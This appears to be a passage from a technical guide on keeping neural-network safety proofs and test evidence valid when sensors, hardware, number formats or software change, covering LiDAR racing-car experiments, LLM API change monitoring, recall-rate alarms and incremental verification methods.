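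Ivanov and colleagues then tested all twelve controllers on the real car, in a hallway with the same dimensions as in the proof. Each controller made ten runs with most of the shiny surfaces covered and ten with them uncovered. A run counted as safe if the car hit no wall, which is less demanding than staying 0.3 m away. The table groups the results by training method (DDPG and TD3 are two reinforcement-learning algorithms) and by whether Verisig had completed the proof.

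| Controllers | Proof completed | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 trained with DDPG | Yes | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| 4 trained with DDPG | No | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 5 trained with TD3 | Yes | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| 1 trained with TD3 | No | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The proof assumed that every LiDAR ray returns the distance to the first wall it meets, but a shiny surface can deflect a ray, and the LiDAR then registers open space in that direction. This caused two verified controllers to crash in 18 of 20 runs. The proof remained correct, but only for a car whose LiDAR behaves as modeled. Covering the shiny surfaces largely restored the assumption, though LiDAR faults still caused crashes in about one run in ten.

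The training method predicted safety in the uncovered hallway far better than the proof did. However, the proofs were harder to complete for the two fragile controllers, where Verisig needed slices of 0.2 cm, while 0.5 cm was enough for the five sturdy ones. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that a network that needs thinner slices may be more sensitive to disturbances of its input. Seven controllers are too few to make this a rule, but recording how hard a proof was to complete takes no extra effort.

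The researchers also reproduced the failures in simulation by deleting five rays near the corner. One of the fragile controllers stayed safe in only 24% of runs, compared with 75% and 83% for two TD3 controllers. A team that plans to fit a new LiDAR could measure how it responds to glass and polished metal, add those faults to the simulator, and find out which controllers stay safe before testing on a real car. Training a controller to tolerate such faults is harder, and Ivanov and colleagues did not succeed when they tried to train one that tolerated missing rays.

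Even a replacement LiDAR of the same type would need checking. The model had a maximum range of 5 m because this unit was unreliable beyond that, and the researchers left out the side rays because of a hardware fault. Another unit might not have these limitations, or might have others.

### Cameras and LiDAR on road vehicles

Carmakers face sensor changes whenever they put the same software on a new vehicle, because even identical cameras are mounted in different positions. Embacher, Holtz and colleagues (2025), most of them at Mercedes-Benz, measured the effect of position alone in *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection*. They used a driving simulator to record the same scenes with two sets of six cameras, one placed as on an SUV and the other as on a subcompact car, closer together and 50 cm lower.

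Detectors trained on one set were significantly less accurate on the other. The most robust designs build an overhead map of the scene and use the known camera positions to find the matching part of each image. An engineer who expects to change vehicles can consider this when choosing a design.

Embacher and colleagues also converted the SUV recordings into images from the subcompact's viewpoint, using a neural network that learns a 3D model of each scene. Training on the converted images recovered much of the lost accuracy. The converted images are less suitable as test evidence, because the network's images had about twice the squared error for the new viewpoint as for the original one, and a detector's mistakes on them could come from the conversion.

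*Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection* (Tanaka, Tan and Yamashita, 2025) compares LiDAR object detectors using data from two vehicles from the Japanese company TIER IV. A robotaxi carried one 128-beam LiDAR on the roof and smaller ones around it. A bus had several units at the front, rear and corners, because a single roof unit would leave large blind spots around such a tall vehicle. The paper measures accuracy by mean average precision (mAP), which rewards a detector for finding objects without false alarms and averages the result over the object classes. A detector trained on data from the taxi scored 53.1 mAP on data from the bus, compared with 62.0 for one trained on data from the bus itself. The taxi-trained detector was worst at detecting other buses, scoring 36.4 for that class. Training on data from both vehicles raised that score to 86.6.

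Training on both vehicles and then fine-tuning for each gave the best averages, but not the best score for every class. On the taxi, mAP rose from 58.6 to 64.7, while the pedestrian score fell from 67.6 to 65.0. A company that checked only the average would approve a detector that had become worse at finding people. After retraining for a new sensor, engineers should compare each safety-relevant class separately.

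The beam count on a LiDAR's data sheet is a poor guide to whether two units are interchangeable. *GBlobs* (2025) lists three widely used driving datasets. Two come from 64-beam units, but one has 118,000 points per scan and the other 160,000. The third comes from a 32-beam unit and has 25,000. The vertical field of view differs in all three.

*MR-LiDAR* (2026), by contrast, found that roadside units with 80 and 128 beams detected objects about equally well, because their downward-pointing beams were arranged almost identically and the larger unit's extra beams added little. The number of beams reaching an object was more informative than the total number. For cars within 20 m, the number reaching the car ranged from 4.5 with a 16-beam unit to 67.5 with the 80-beam unit. Over that range, the overlap between the predicted and true outlines of objects improved by an estimated 11 or 18 percentage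 points, depending on the detector. An assumption record for a LiDAR should therefore give the beam angles and mounting height as well as the model name.

Simulating a cheaper LiDAR by deleting beams from existing recordings can understate or overstate the sensor's performance. *RESOLVE* (2026) compares such thinned data with recordings from real units. With a real 16-beam unit, the detection score for pedestrians was 0.95 out of 1. With 128-beam data thinned to 16 beams, it was 29.5% lower within 50 m and 37.9% lower between 50 and 70 m. But 128-beam data thinned to 64 beams gave better results within 70 m than a real 64-beam unit did. A team that relied on thinned data could therefore approve a sensor that performs worse on the road than in the test.

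If engineers remove a type of sensor altogether, such as the radar from a car that also has cameras, a network that took radar readings as inputs can no longer run, so they have to train and verify a new one. They can still use the old recordings by deleting the radar channel and running the new network on the same scenes. Unlike deleting LiDAR beams, this reproduces the new inputs exactly, as long as the cameras stay the same.

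## Detecting a broken assumption

Engineers who replace a sensor know that they need new recordings, but other changes happen without their knowledge. A technician may upgrade a scanner, a cloud provider may move a model to cheaper GPUs, or a forklift may knock a camera out of line. A record of assumptions helps only if a person or program compares it with the actual system. Different comparisons are possible before release, at start-up and during operation.

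### Rerunning reference inputs before release

Before releasing an update, engineers can run the component on the same reference inputs in the old and new environments and compare the outputs. These inputs can be unlabeled recordings from real operation.

The set should combine ordinary inputs with inputs near a decision boundary. Rane's lowest-margin images revealed conversion problems that random images missed. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, explain mathematically why near-ties are so sensitive in language models. Take two tokens whose scores differ by g. At temperature T, the model picks the higher-scoring one with probability p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T)). If an update shifts the gap by a small amount δ, the squared signal-to-noise ratio of a single answer is

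(δ / T)² × p(1 − p)

As T approaches zero, the ratio grows without limit if two tokens are exactly tied, because p stays at ½. Otherwise, p(1 − p) shrinks faster than 1/T² grows, and the signal disappears. At T = 0.001, a shift of 0.01 turns an even split into a 99.995% preference for one token. If the gap between the two tokens had been 1, the model would have picked the same token before and after the shift.

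Chauvin and colleagues use the term "border inputs" for prompts where a model's top answers are nearly tied. They find them by sending each prompt three times at temperature zero and keeping those that produce more than one answer. This works because rounding and changing batches make real services slightly random. Among 20,000 short prompts, they found 105 to 1,182 border inputs for each of nine models. By sending five of these prompts three times each, they could distinguish the original models from slightly altered copies with an AUC of 0.90. The best competing method that uses only the text reached 0.61 at the same cost.

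A prompt that produces a near-tie in one model is hardly more likely than any other prompt to produce one in a different model, so engineers have to search for new near-ties after approving a retrained or fine-tuned model.

When a near-tie is decided differently than before, something has changed, but the change isn't necessarily harmful. In the invented factory vehicle, a frame whose score moves from 0.401 to 0.399 no longer triggers the brakes, although the shift of 0.002 is well within the rounding allowance of 0.02. Engineers should therefore record the size of the shifts as well as the number of changed decisions.

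The comparison also has to cover every batch size the component will run with, and it should use the final build with debugging tools off. Anthropic's engineers missed a fault that depended on the batch size and could disappear under debugging. For example, a tool that reads out intermediate values can stop a compiler from fusing two operations, so the tested program no longer performs the same computation as the released one.

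### Exact match or tolerance

If an update should not affect the arithmetic, engineers can require bit-identical outputs and investigate any difference. This standard is realistic for a new image decoder or an integer network, and sometimes for a library update. *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (Zhang, Foerster and colleagues, 2024) reports no measured difference in an image classifier's outputs after a change of CUDA version on the same GPU. After a move to a processor that adds in a different order, nearly every output may differ slightly, so engineers need a tolerance.

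A tolerance for the final output can come from the proof, like the factory vehicle's 0.02, or from a performance requirement. But later layers can hide an error in an earlier one, at least on the inputs tested. *TAO* avoids this by setting two kinds of limit for each operation in the network, such as a matrix multiplication.

The theoretical limit is a worst-case rounding bound like the one in Murray's certifier. For a float32 sum of 3,072 terms, it is about 0.00018 times the sum of the terms' absolute values. The error gets this large only if all the rounding errors have the same sign. If they are independent and average zero, the total error is at most about 4u√k times the sum of the absolute values with a probability of at least 99.93%, where k is the number of additions and u is the largest relative error of a single rounding. For the same sum, 4u√k is about 0.000013.

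To set the empirical limit, the researchers ran 50 inputs through each model on four types of Nvidia GPU and compared the GPUs in pairs. For each operation, they recorded the median, maximum and other percentiles of the size of the differences between two GPUs' outputs. They set the limit at each percentile to three times the highest value they found for it. A new run passes if its differences stay below the limits at every percentile, in both absolute and relative terms.

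For example, suppose calibration gives a median difference of at most 0.000002 and a largest difference of at most 0.00004. The limits are then 0.000006 and 0.00012. A new build with a median difference of 0.00001 fails even if its largest difference is only 0.00005. An engineer who checked only the largest difference would miss this small but widespread shift.

For the two language models in the study, the measured differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical limits. The researchers also simulated an attacker who alters intermediate values to force a chosen answer. No attack succeeded within the empirical limits, but up to 2.4% of attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded within the probabilistic limits. Normal runs on 1,000 inputs raised no false alarms.

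The empirical limits apply only to the hardware and software used for calibration. A new device or library can exceed them without being faulty, so engineers have to calibrate again. They should first find out why the differences grew, because calibrating on a faulty device would set limits that allow the fault.

Limits for each operation also help locate a fault. *TAO* splits the network into parts, finds the first part whose outputs exceed the limits, and then splits that part again. When it split the network in two each time, it needed 11 to 13 rounds to isolate one operation in models with 1,000 to 5,000 operations.

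Differences within the limits can still flip a near-tie, so *TAO* suggests fixing a tie-break rule in advance, such as alphabetical order. A safety-critical component could instead choose the safer option. For example, the factory vehicle could brake whenever the score is within 0.001 of the threshold. Engineers would have to add such a rule before verification because it changes the component's behavior.

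### Comparing the environment with the record at start-up

At start-up, a program can compare software versions, settings, file hashes and the device name with the assumption record. The settings that the *TAO* researchers held fixed are a good starting list for Nvidia GPUs:

- fixed random seeds
- fast-math off
- TF32 off
- autotuning off
- deterministic modes on in Nvidia's CUDA, cuDNN and cuBLAS libraries

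Together, the deterministic settings slowed Qwen3-8B by only 0.3%. *TAO* also hashes the weights and the network's structure separately, so a mismatch shows which of the two has changed.

Engineers must decide in advance how to respond to a mismatch. The factory vehicle could be kept from moving, while a hospital might let the AI run but ignore its recommendations until someone has investigated. The program should also run a few reference inputs. If the hardware, software and order of addition are the same as before, the outputs should match bit for bit, and a difference may come from a hidden setting or a defective processor.

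A start-up check cannot detect that someone has remounted a camera at a different height. It also misses anything that changes later, such as a library that loads after the check and changes how the program handles very small numbers. Some servers run for months without restarting, so their operators should repeat the check on a schedule.

### Inferring the platform from the outputs

A customer who rents a model from a cloud provider cannot read the device name, so they normally have to trust the provider's description. Zhang and colleagues show that a model's outputs can reveal its processor and software, because platforms that round differently produce certain bit patterns in the scores at different rates. The researchers asked a language model for random words 256 times on each platform, then trained a classifier to recognize the platform from the bits of the scores.

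One experiment tested a classifier on 18 combinations of three GPUs, two number formats and three versions of attention, the operation that relates the tokens of a text to each other. The classifier identified the right combination 83.9% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. It made no mistakes in bfloat16 but was right only 64% to 74% of the time in float16. In a more realistic test with the serving engine SGLang on cloud GPUs, it picked the right combination out of 16 99.1% of the time.

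These results require reference outputs from the same model on every candidate platform, and the batch size has to match. When the researchers trained the classifier on other language models and used it to identify only the number format, its average accuracy was between 23% and 60%, compared with 25% for guessing.

For image classifiers, Zhang and colleagues also searched for images that two platforms classify differently. They found none that distinguished a Quadro RTX 8000 from a GeForce RTX 2080 Ti, which has very similar specifications. That is a problem for a customer who wants proof that they received the promised GPU. It is mildly reassuring for someone who relies on a safety result, because ordinary inputs are unlikely to reveal a difference when a deliberate search did not.

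Many services return only text without scores. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts whose answers depend on tiny numerical differences. When asked whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup, one model gave "yes" a probability of 38% on an A100 and 56% on an H100 with different software.

The researchers built 30 systems from four serving engines, six versions of attention and three GPUs. At temperature zero, they identified the engine, attention version and GPU correctly every time, in some cases with only 113 prompts. They already had reference answers for these systems, so this was closer to matching a known platform than to recognizing an unknown one. With random sampling, average accuracy for the GPU fell to between 58% and 78%, compared with 33% for guessing.

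A customer could save such answers on the day of the safety test, then ask the same questions later and compare the answers. This would catch a provider that has changed platforms without saying so, but it might miss one that is trying to hide the change, because a little random noise in the calculation can mask the platform's fingerprint.

### Watching inputs and outputs during operation

The simplest check on a medical image is to read the scanner's software version from the file header and compare it with the version on record. In the Scottish mammography case, this check could have flagged the software upgrade on the first image taken after it.

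If a proof covers only certain inputs, a run-time guard can check whether each new input is among them. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu describe this for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018). They grouped inputs with the same correct advisory into clusters. They then used a verifier to prove that the network gives that advisory throughout a region around each cluster's center. One region contains every input whose five scaled values differ from (0.19, 0.31, 0.28, 0.33, 0.33) by a total of at most 0.28. An input of (0.25, 0.31, 0.20, 0.33, 0.40) differs by 0.06 + 0.08 + 0.07 = 0.21, so the proof applies. For an input outside every proved region, the guard would trigger a fail-safe action.

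The verifier completed proofs for 177 regions, but for 52 of them the proof rules out only particular wrong advisories. Păsăreanu and colleagues propose the guards but don't test them. Such a guard suits a network with five inputs better than one that reads photographs, because camera noise alone can move an image outside its proved region. The guard also can't detect a wrong input that falls inside a proved region.

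For language models, repeating a single prompt can serve as an output monitor. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 commercial endpoints (addresses where a provider offers a model) every hour for more than four months. Their method sends a very short prompt, such as the letter "x", and records the log probabilities for the first token of the reply. These values fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so requiring an exact match would raise constant false alarms.

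Chauvin and colleagues use a permutation test instead. They average each token's value separately over earlier and later requests, and measure how much the averages differ. They repeatedly shuffle all the requests into two random groups and count how often these groups differ at least as much. If this rarely happens, something has probably changed. At six of the ten providers, they found 36 likely changes in about 31 endpoint-years, or slightly more than one per endpoint per year. A customer who tests a rented model once should therefore not expect the result to hold for years.

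Hourly monitoring with this method would cost about $0.14 a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, but only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on the marketplace OpenRouter return these values. In a 2026 study, Chauvin and colleagues used border inputs, which work without these values, to check 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. In its public changelog, one provider confirmed that it had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different model. Neither method shows whether the weights, the software or the hardware changed, or whether the new version is less safe, so an alarm is a reason to repeat the safety tests.

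### An alarm limit for the recall rate

A clinic can monitor how many women its AI system recalls, but it needs to know how much the rate varies by chance. If the system normally recalls a share p of women, the rate in a batch of n screens has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p) / n). For a normal rate of 11% and batches of 200, this is

√(0.11 × 0.89 / 200) ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points

An alarm limit three standard deviations above the normal recall rate is about 17.6%. A normal batch has around 22 recalls, and the alarm goes off at 36, which happens by chance in about one batch in 500. If the rate jumps to 24%, close to the lowest monthly figure after the Scottish upgrade, a batch averages about 48 recalls and exceeds the limit 98% of the time, so the clinic would probably notice within one batch.

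Smaller shifts take longer to detect. If the rate rises to 14%, only about one batch in 15 exceeds the limit. The clinic can also check the rate over every 2,000 screens against a second limit of 13.1%, which is three standard deviations above normal. The formula accounts only for chance variation in the rate. The rate also varies with the season and the mix of patients, so the clinic should use the spread of its past batches if that is wider.

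The recall rate barely changes when the system misses more cancers. About 8 in 1,000 women have a detectable cancer, so a batch of 200 contains one or two. If a change lowers the share of cancers that the system flags from 90% to 70%, the average number flagged per batch falls from 1.4 to 1.1, and the recall rate falls by less than 0.2 percentage points. The drop in that share reaches three standard deviations only after about 20 cancers, which takes around 2,500 screens. The clinic also has to wait for the diagnoses, some of which take years.

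A lower alarm limit, here 4.4%, catches a system whose scores have fallen for everyone, but not one whose scores have fallen only for women with cancer. Running the system on stored images of known cancers would reveal a software fault of that kind, but would not test the scanner. Staff can check the scanner by regularly imaging a test object and comparing the picture with an earlier one.

### Estimating whether a proof's assumptions hold

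Some assumptions are not written in any file or setting, such as how a vehicle responds to steering or how noisy its sensors are. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, estimate during operation how likely such assumptions are to hold. Their method has three steps:

1. Engineers prove that the system is safe if certain assumptions hold.
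2. They build a monitor for each assumption, which outputs a confidence between 0 and 1. They calibrate it on past runs so that, when the monitor outputs 0.8, the assumption holds about 80% of the time.
3. They combine the outputs into one estimate. If the proof needs both of two assumptions, the simplest way is to multiply. Confidences of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72.

Ruchkin and colleagues tested this on two simulated systems with neural-network controllers. A weak car had to gather speed to climb a hill within 110 steps, and an underwater vehicle had to stay between 10 and 50 meters from a pipeline. For each system, one monitor estimated whether it had started in, or was now in, a state the proof covers. A second monitor tested whether the last few observations fitted the assumed physics. The researchers broke the assumptions in some runs, for instance by making the hill steeper or jamming one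 of the vehicle's fins.

The table gives each estimate's AUC for predicting whether the system would stay safe or, in the car's case, reach the top in time.

| Estimate | Car | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| State monitor alone | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Physics monitor alone | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Product of the two | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Logistic regression on both | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Bayesian estimate from both | 0.76 | 0.92 |

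Combining the monitors helped in both systems. The last two methods need recordings of both monitors running together, while the product lets separate teams develop and calibrate their monitors independently.

None of these estimates is accurate enough for a final decision about safety. The product was wrong by an average of 13 percentage points for the car and 11 for the underwater vehicle, and within some ranges of confidence it overstated safety by about 18 points. Calibrating the monitors more cautiously removed the overstatement for the underwater vehicle but raised the average error there to 31 points. For the car, it barely reduced the overstatement. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using the estimate as an early warning.

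The mathematical guarantee is also modest. Suppose two monitors each check one assumption, their confidences are each wrong by at most e, and the assumptions are independent in a certain sense. If the product of the two confidences is x, both assumptions hold with a probability of at least (x − e)². With x = 0.9 and e = 0.1, that minimum is only 64%. The error bounds were derived for two assumptions, and a real assumption record has many more.

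Whether sensors fail independently matters most when a system has redundant sensors and the proof needs only one of them to work. If two sensors each work 90% of the time and fail independently, at least one works 99% of the time. If they always fail together, as they might in fog, at least one works only 90% of the time, and a monitor that assumes independence would underestimate the risk of failure by a factor of ten. When the proof needs both sensors, assuming independence is harmless here because the monitor would estimate that both work 81% of the time, which is below the true 90%.

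A monitor can share a fault with the component it checks. In both simulations, the monitors read the same measurements as the controller, so a sensor error that looked like plausible motion could go undetected by both. On the verified racing cars, a monitor that used only the LiDAR might have treated the false gaps caused by shiny surfaces as real openings. Engineers can reduce this risk by giving the monitor a separate source of information, such as a second type of distance sensor that detects shiny surfaces reliably.

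## Deciding what to verify again after a change

When a start-up check or a monitor reveals a change, engineers have to decide how much of their evidence still applies. They usually repeat the whole safety assessment for a retrained model. *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) proposes keeping the unaffected parts of the safety case and reassessing only the rest. In this approach, a person who understands the safety case, rather than software, has to assess the change and explain the reasoning in a change impact report.

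### A decision procedure

Engineers should go through these steps separately for each proof and each test result, because one can survive a change that invalidates another.

1. Find the first affected link in the chain from the sensor to the decision threshold. If several changes arrive together, start from the earliest and assess them in combination.
2. Compare the outputs of that link before and after the change. If they are bit-identical for every input that the safety result covers, and nothing later in the chain has changed, the result carries over.
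3. If the outputs differ, look for a proved limit on how far the change can move the final scores. A proof carries over if that limit is smaller than its spare margin.
4. Otherwise, verify again from the first affected link onward.

Step 2 requires an argument that covers every input. For an integer network, engineers can show that no sum overflows and that neither processor clips intermediate results. For a function with a single float32 input, they can try every value. Agreement on a sample doesn't preserve a proof, because a certified region contains far more images than anyone can try. If 12,000 randomly chosen inputs give identical outputs on both processors, engineers can be 95% confident only that fewer than 1 in 4,000 inputs chosen the same way would give different outputs.

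A test result is easier to keep valid after a change. If the new build makes the same decision as the old one on every stored test image, the old count of mistakes still holds, and the engineers don't have to label anything again.

The first affected link determines which stored data they can use:

| First affected link | Data that remain usable | Work to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor or its mounting | Descriptions of the test scenes | Record and label new data; prove robustness for new reference images |
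| Decoder or resizing | Original camera files | Replay the files; measure how far each reference image has moved |
| Weights or number format | Arrays that entered the network | Rerun the test; prove the property again, perhaps with parts of the old proof |
| Library, compiler or processor | Arrays that entered the network | Rerun the test; check that the network still computes the same function; recalculate the rounding allowance |
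| Decision threshold | Scores from the last test | Recount the decisions; compare each guaranteed score with the new threshold |

A new threshold therefore takes minutes to assess, while a new camera can take months.

### Worked example: from float32 to float16

Suppose a certified image has a margin of 2.0, and the network's sensitivity times the certified distance is 1.4, which leaves 0.6 to spare. The rounding allowance in float32 is 0.0001, so the certificate holds easily. The company then wants to move the network to a cheaper chip that computes in float16.

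The largest relative rounding error, u, is 2¹³ or 8,192 times as large in float16 as in float32. The allowance grows by at least the same factor, because the term (1 + u)ⁿ − 1 in Murray's bound grows slightly faster than u does. The new allowance is therefore at least

0.0001 × 8,192 ≈ 0.82

This exceeds the spare margin of 0.6, so the engineers cannot reuse the certificate. The certificate may still hold, because the allowance describes the worst case and the actual errors may be much smaller.

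Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety-argument templates for the British defense laboratory Dstl, distinguish a reason to doubt a claim from a reason to believe the opposite. The failed inequality is only a reason to doubt the certificate, so the engineers need better evidence before they release the float16 version. A misclassified image within the certified distance would prove the certificate false for that version, and the engineers would have to withdraw any copies already in use.

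Accepting a shorter distance can make the certificate valid. With an allowance of 0.82, the sensitivity term must stay below 1.18, which limits the distance to about 84% of the original. That figure is optimistic, because 0.82 is the smallest the allowance could be and converting the weights to float16 also changes them slightly. Murray's float64 measurements can reduce the allowance, but even with them no image passed in float16.

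Moving from float32 to float64 is much easier. Float64 can store every float32 weight exactly and has smaller rounding errors, so the old allowance for rounding error is more than enough if the rest of the computation stays the same.

### Reusing parts of an earlier proof

If the weights change or the inputs cover a wider range, engineers may be able to reuse parts of the old proof. Many verifiers go through a network layer by layer, calculating a range that contains every possible output of each. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (Cheng and Yan, 2020) shows how to reuse these stored ranges.

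Their example has two inputs between −1 and 1 and these neurons, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero:

n₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂)  
n₂ = ReLU(−2x₁ + x₂)  
n₃ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)  
n₄ = ReLU(2n₁ + 2n₂ − n₃)

The old proof shows that the network is safe whenever n₄ is between 0 and 12. Suppose the inputs can now reach 1.1. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 12.4 for n₄, which exceeds the proof's limit of 12. But that calculation assumes n₁ and n₂ can peak together. They can't, because n₁ peaks at x₁ = 1.1, x₂ = −1 and n₂ peaks at x₁ = −1, x₂ = 1.1. An exact solver finds that the maximum of n₄ is 6.2. The old range therefore still contains every value of n₄, and the rest of the proof applies unchanged.

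If retraining has changed the weights slightly, engineers check each new layer separately against the ranges from the earlier verification. They show that every input in the layer's old input range still gives an output in its old output range. These checks are independent, so they can run in parallel. If one fails, the engineers widen that layer's output range and continue through the following layers until the results fit inside an old range again. In the worst case the results never fit, and they have to verify the whole network again.

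Cheng and Yan tested the method on a one-tenth-scale car whose network uses a camera image to pick the next point to steer toward. Verifying the network again after widening the input range took 0.16% to 5.27% of the original verification time. Verifying it again after retraining took 4.19% to 37.52%, counting only the slowest of the parallel checks. The study covered only four updates, and the proofs left out the convolutional layers, largely because the verification tools couldn't handle them.

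A related method stores a *template*, a region of values at one layer for which a verifier has already proved the rest of the network safe. If all the values a new input region can produce at that layer lie inside the template, the verifier can stop there. *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* (Ugare, Singh and Misailovic, 2022) applied this to networks with quantized or pruned weights (pruning sets small weights to zero). Its tool, FANC, first adjusts the old templates and checks that they are still valid for the new network, which must have the same architecture as the old one.

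FANC verified quantized networks up to 4.1 times as fast as the same verifier without templates. Including the time spent making the templates, it verified the original and one new version at 0.99 to 2.35 times the normal speed. FANC helped with disturbances of a few pixels or a small patch, and with rotation and brightness changes, but brought no overall gain for disturbances that can alter every pixel, which are the usual subject of robustness proofs.

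Engineers can estimate in advance whether templates will help by running sample images through both networks and finding the largest relative difference at any layer. When FANC's developers pruned 60% of a digit classifier's weights, this difference was 0.1 and verification ran 2.78 times as fast. At 70%, the difference was 0.16 and the speedup had almost disappeared.

*Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) explains why template reuse can even slow verification down. Suppose a network has seven layers that each take the same time to verify, and the template is at the second. If the template covers 90% of the cases, the verifier skips the last five layers for those cases, which is 0.9 × 5/7, or 64% of the work. If it covers only 20%, the verifier skips 14%, and making and checking templates can take more time than that saves. Coverage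 tends to be low when different inputs switch different neurons on and off, because a template wide enough for all of them is usually too imprecise to prove anything. The paper's tool places templates automatically and omits them where they are unlikely to help. It was on average 1.13 times as fast as an existing template method, so recent progress on this approach has been modest.

### Incremental verification

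Complete verifiers often split a hard problem into cases, such as "this neuron's input is negative" and "this neuron's input is zero or positive", and keep splitting until they can settle every case. Finding useful splits takes much of the time. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool, IVAN, that saves the splits from the old proof, removes those that helped little, and starts the new proof with the rest. In the paper's small example, verifying an updated network takes nine calculations from scratch and three with IVAN.

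IVAN uses the old splits only to guide its search. It proves every case again for the new weights, so the new result doesn't depend on the old one still holding.

| Network | Speed-up with 16-bit weights | Speed-up with 8-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 4.43 | 2.02 |
| Digits, convolutional | 3.09 | 1.71 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, convolutional | 2.52 | 1.78 |
| CIFAR-10, wider | 1.87 | 1.53 |
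| CIFAR-10, deeper | 3.21 | 1.25 |
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance | 9.5 | 3.1 |

The savings come mainly from the hardest properties. One proof took 75.54 seconds from scratch and 1.73 seconds with IVAN, while easy proofs took slightly longer with IVAN. Randomly changing every weight by 10% made IVAN slower than starting afresh on four of the five image networks. Incremental verification therefore suits conversion to a shorter number format or light fine-tuning, but not extensive retraining.

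A faster proof covers no more of the device's arithmetic than an ordinary proof from the same verifier. IVAN's image experiments use a floating-point optimization solver, the kind of tool that led to MIPVerify's false proofs, so engineers still need to account for rounding. FANC's "8-bit" networks store their weights as integers but calculate in floating point, so a proof for one of them doesn't cover a device that also calculates in integers.

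Newer tools extend the idea. *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that searches first where a violation seems most likely. It matches IVAN when the property holds and outperforms it when the property is violated, so a team would learn sooner that an update is unsafe. *MUC-G4* (2025) records combinations of cases that the solver found contradictory in the original network and uses them to narrow the search in a compressed one. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reuses contradictions in a similar way when the network stays the same but the property or input range changes, and it gives conditions under which the reuse is sound.

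### Proving that two networks agree

Engineers can prove that the new network behaves like the verified one instead of proving the safety property again. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) defines two versions of this claim for a given set of inputs. Under ε-equivalence, the networks' outputs differ by less than ε. Under top-1 equivalence, both networks always choose the same class.

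Which kind of equivalence to verify depends on the safety property. The proof for the invented factory classifier has a margin of 0.02, so a new version needs ε-equivalence, with ε plus any rounding error within that margin. Top-1 equivalence is enough for the rule that a collision-avoidance network never advises "clear of conflict" in a dangerous situation. *CEG4N* (2022) applies top-1 equivalence to a network and its quantized version.

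Analyzing the two networks separately gives loose bounds on how much their outputs differ. If the analysis shows only that each network's score is between 0 and 10, the scores could differ by as much as 10, even if the networks are almost identical. *NeuroDiff* (2020) therefore calculates bounds on the difference between the values of corresponding neurons, as well as on the values themselves.

Top-1 equivalence often fails over a wide range of inputs, because even a tiny change in the weights can move the boundary between two classes, leaving some inputs between the old boundary and the new one. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) instead propose a property based on the network's confidence in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, which can cover large parts of the input space. This property is useful for a pruned network if the safety case already treats low-confidence answers as unreliable.

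Network size is another limitation. *Geometric Path Enumeration* mentions a test on two digit classifiers that took 64-pixel images as input and had a combined total of 84 ReLU neurons. Later methods have improved on this, but a production vision network has millions of neurons. For most such networks, the practical option is to compare decisions on the test set.

### How many new test cases are enough

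After a sensor change, engineers usually need fresh statistical evidence. If a component fails in a share p of cases, the chance that n independent cases all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, n must be large enough that a component at that limit would pass no more than 5% of the time:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 2,995

About 3,000 failure-free cases are therefore enough. In general, the number is about three divided by the failure rate. If failures occur, the test has to be longer:

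| Failures allowed | Cases needed to support a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7,800 |

Engineers have to choose a row before they start testing. If they plan 3,000 cases but extend the test to 4,700 after seeing one failure, the chance of approving a component that fails exactly 1 time in 1,000 rises from 5% to almost 8%.

A good component can fail the shortest sufficient test by bad luck, so a longer test is sometimes better. The factory classifier's requirement allows 36 misses in 12,000 images, or 0.3%, and a test of 1,000 new obstacle images without a miss would be enough to support that limit. But the classifier missed 0.15% with its old camera. If it does equally well with the new one, it has only a 22% chance of passing this test. A test of 10,000 images with at most 20 misses also supports the 0.3% limit, and the same classifier would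 pass it 92% of the time.

The cases also have to be independent and typical of real use. At 30 frames per second, 3,000 consecutive video frames cover only 100 seconds, and most show nearly the same scene. If the requirement applies separately to daylight, darkness and rain, each condition needs its own 3,000 cases.

For rare conditions, the precision of an estimated detection rate depends mostly on the number of positive cases. With 100 cancers, a clinic can estimate a detection rate of about 90% to within roughly six percentage points. If 8 in 1,000 women screened have a detectable cancer, collecting 100 cases takes about 12,500 screens on the new scanner. Imaging sites that use the same scanner model, software version and settings can pool their results to reach that number sooner.

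### When old recordings still count

Old recordings remain fully valid as evidence if engineers captured them upstream of the first part of the processing chain that the change affects. Camera files, for example, remain valid after a decoder update. After a camera change they don't, but they can still show which scenes are difficult and worth recording again.

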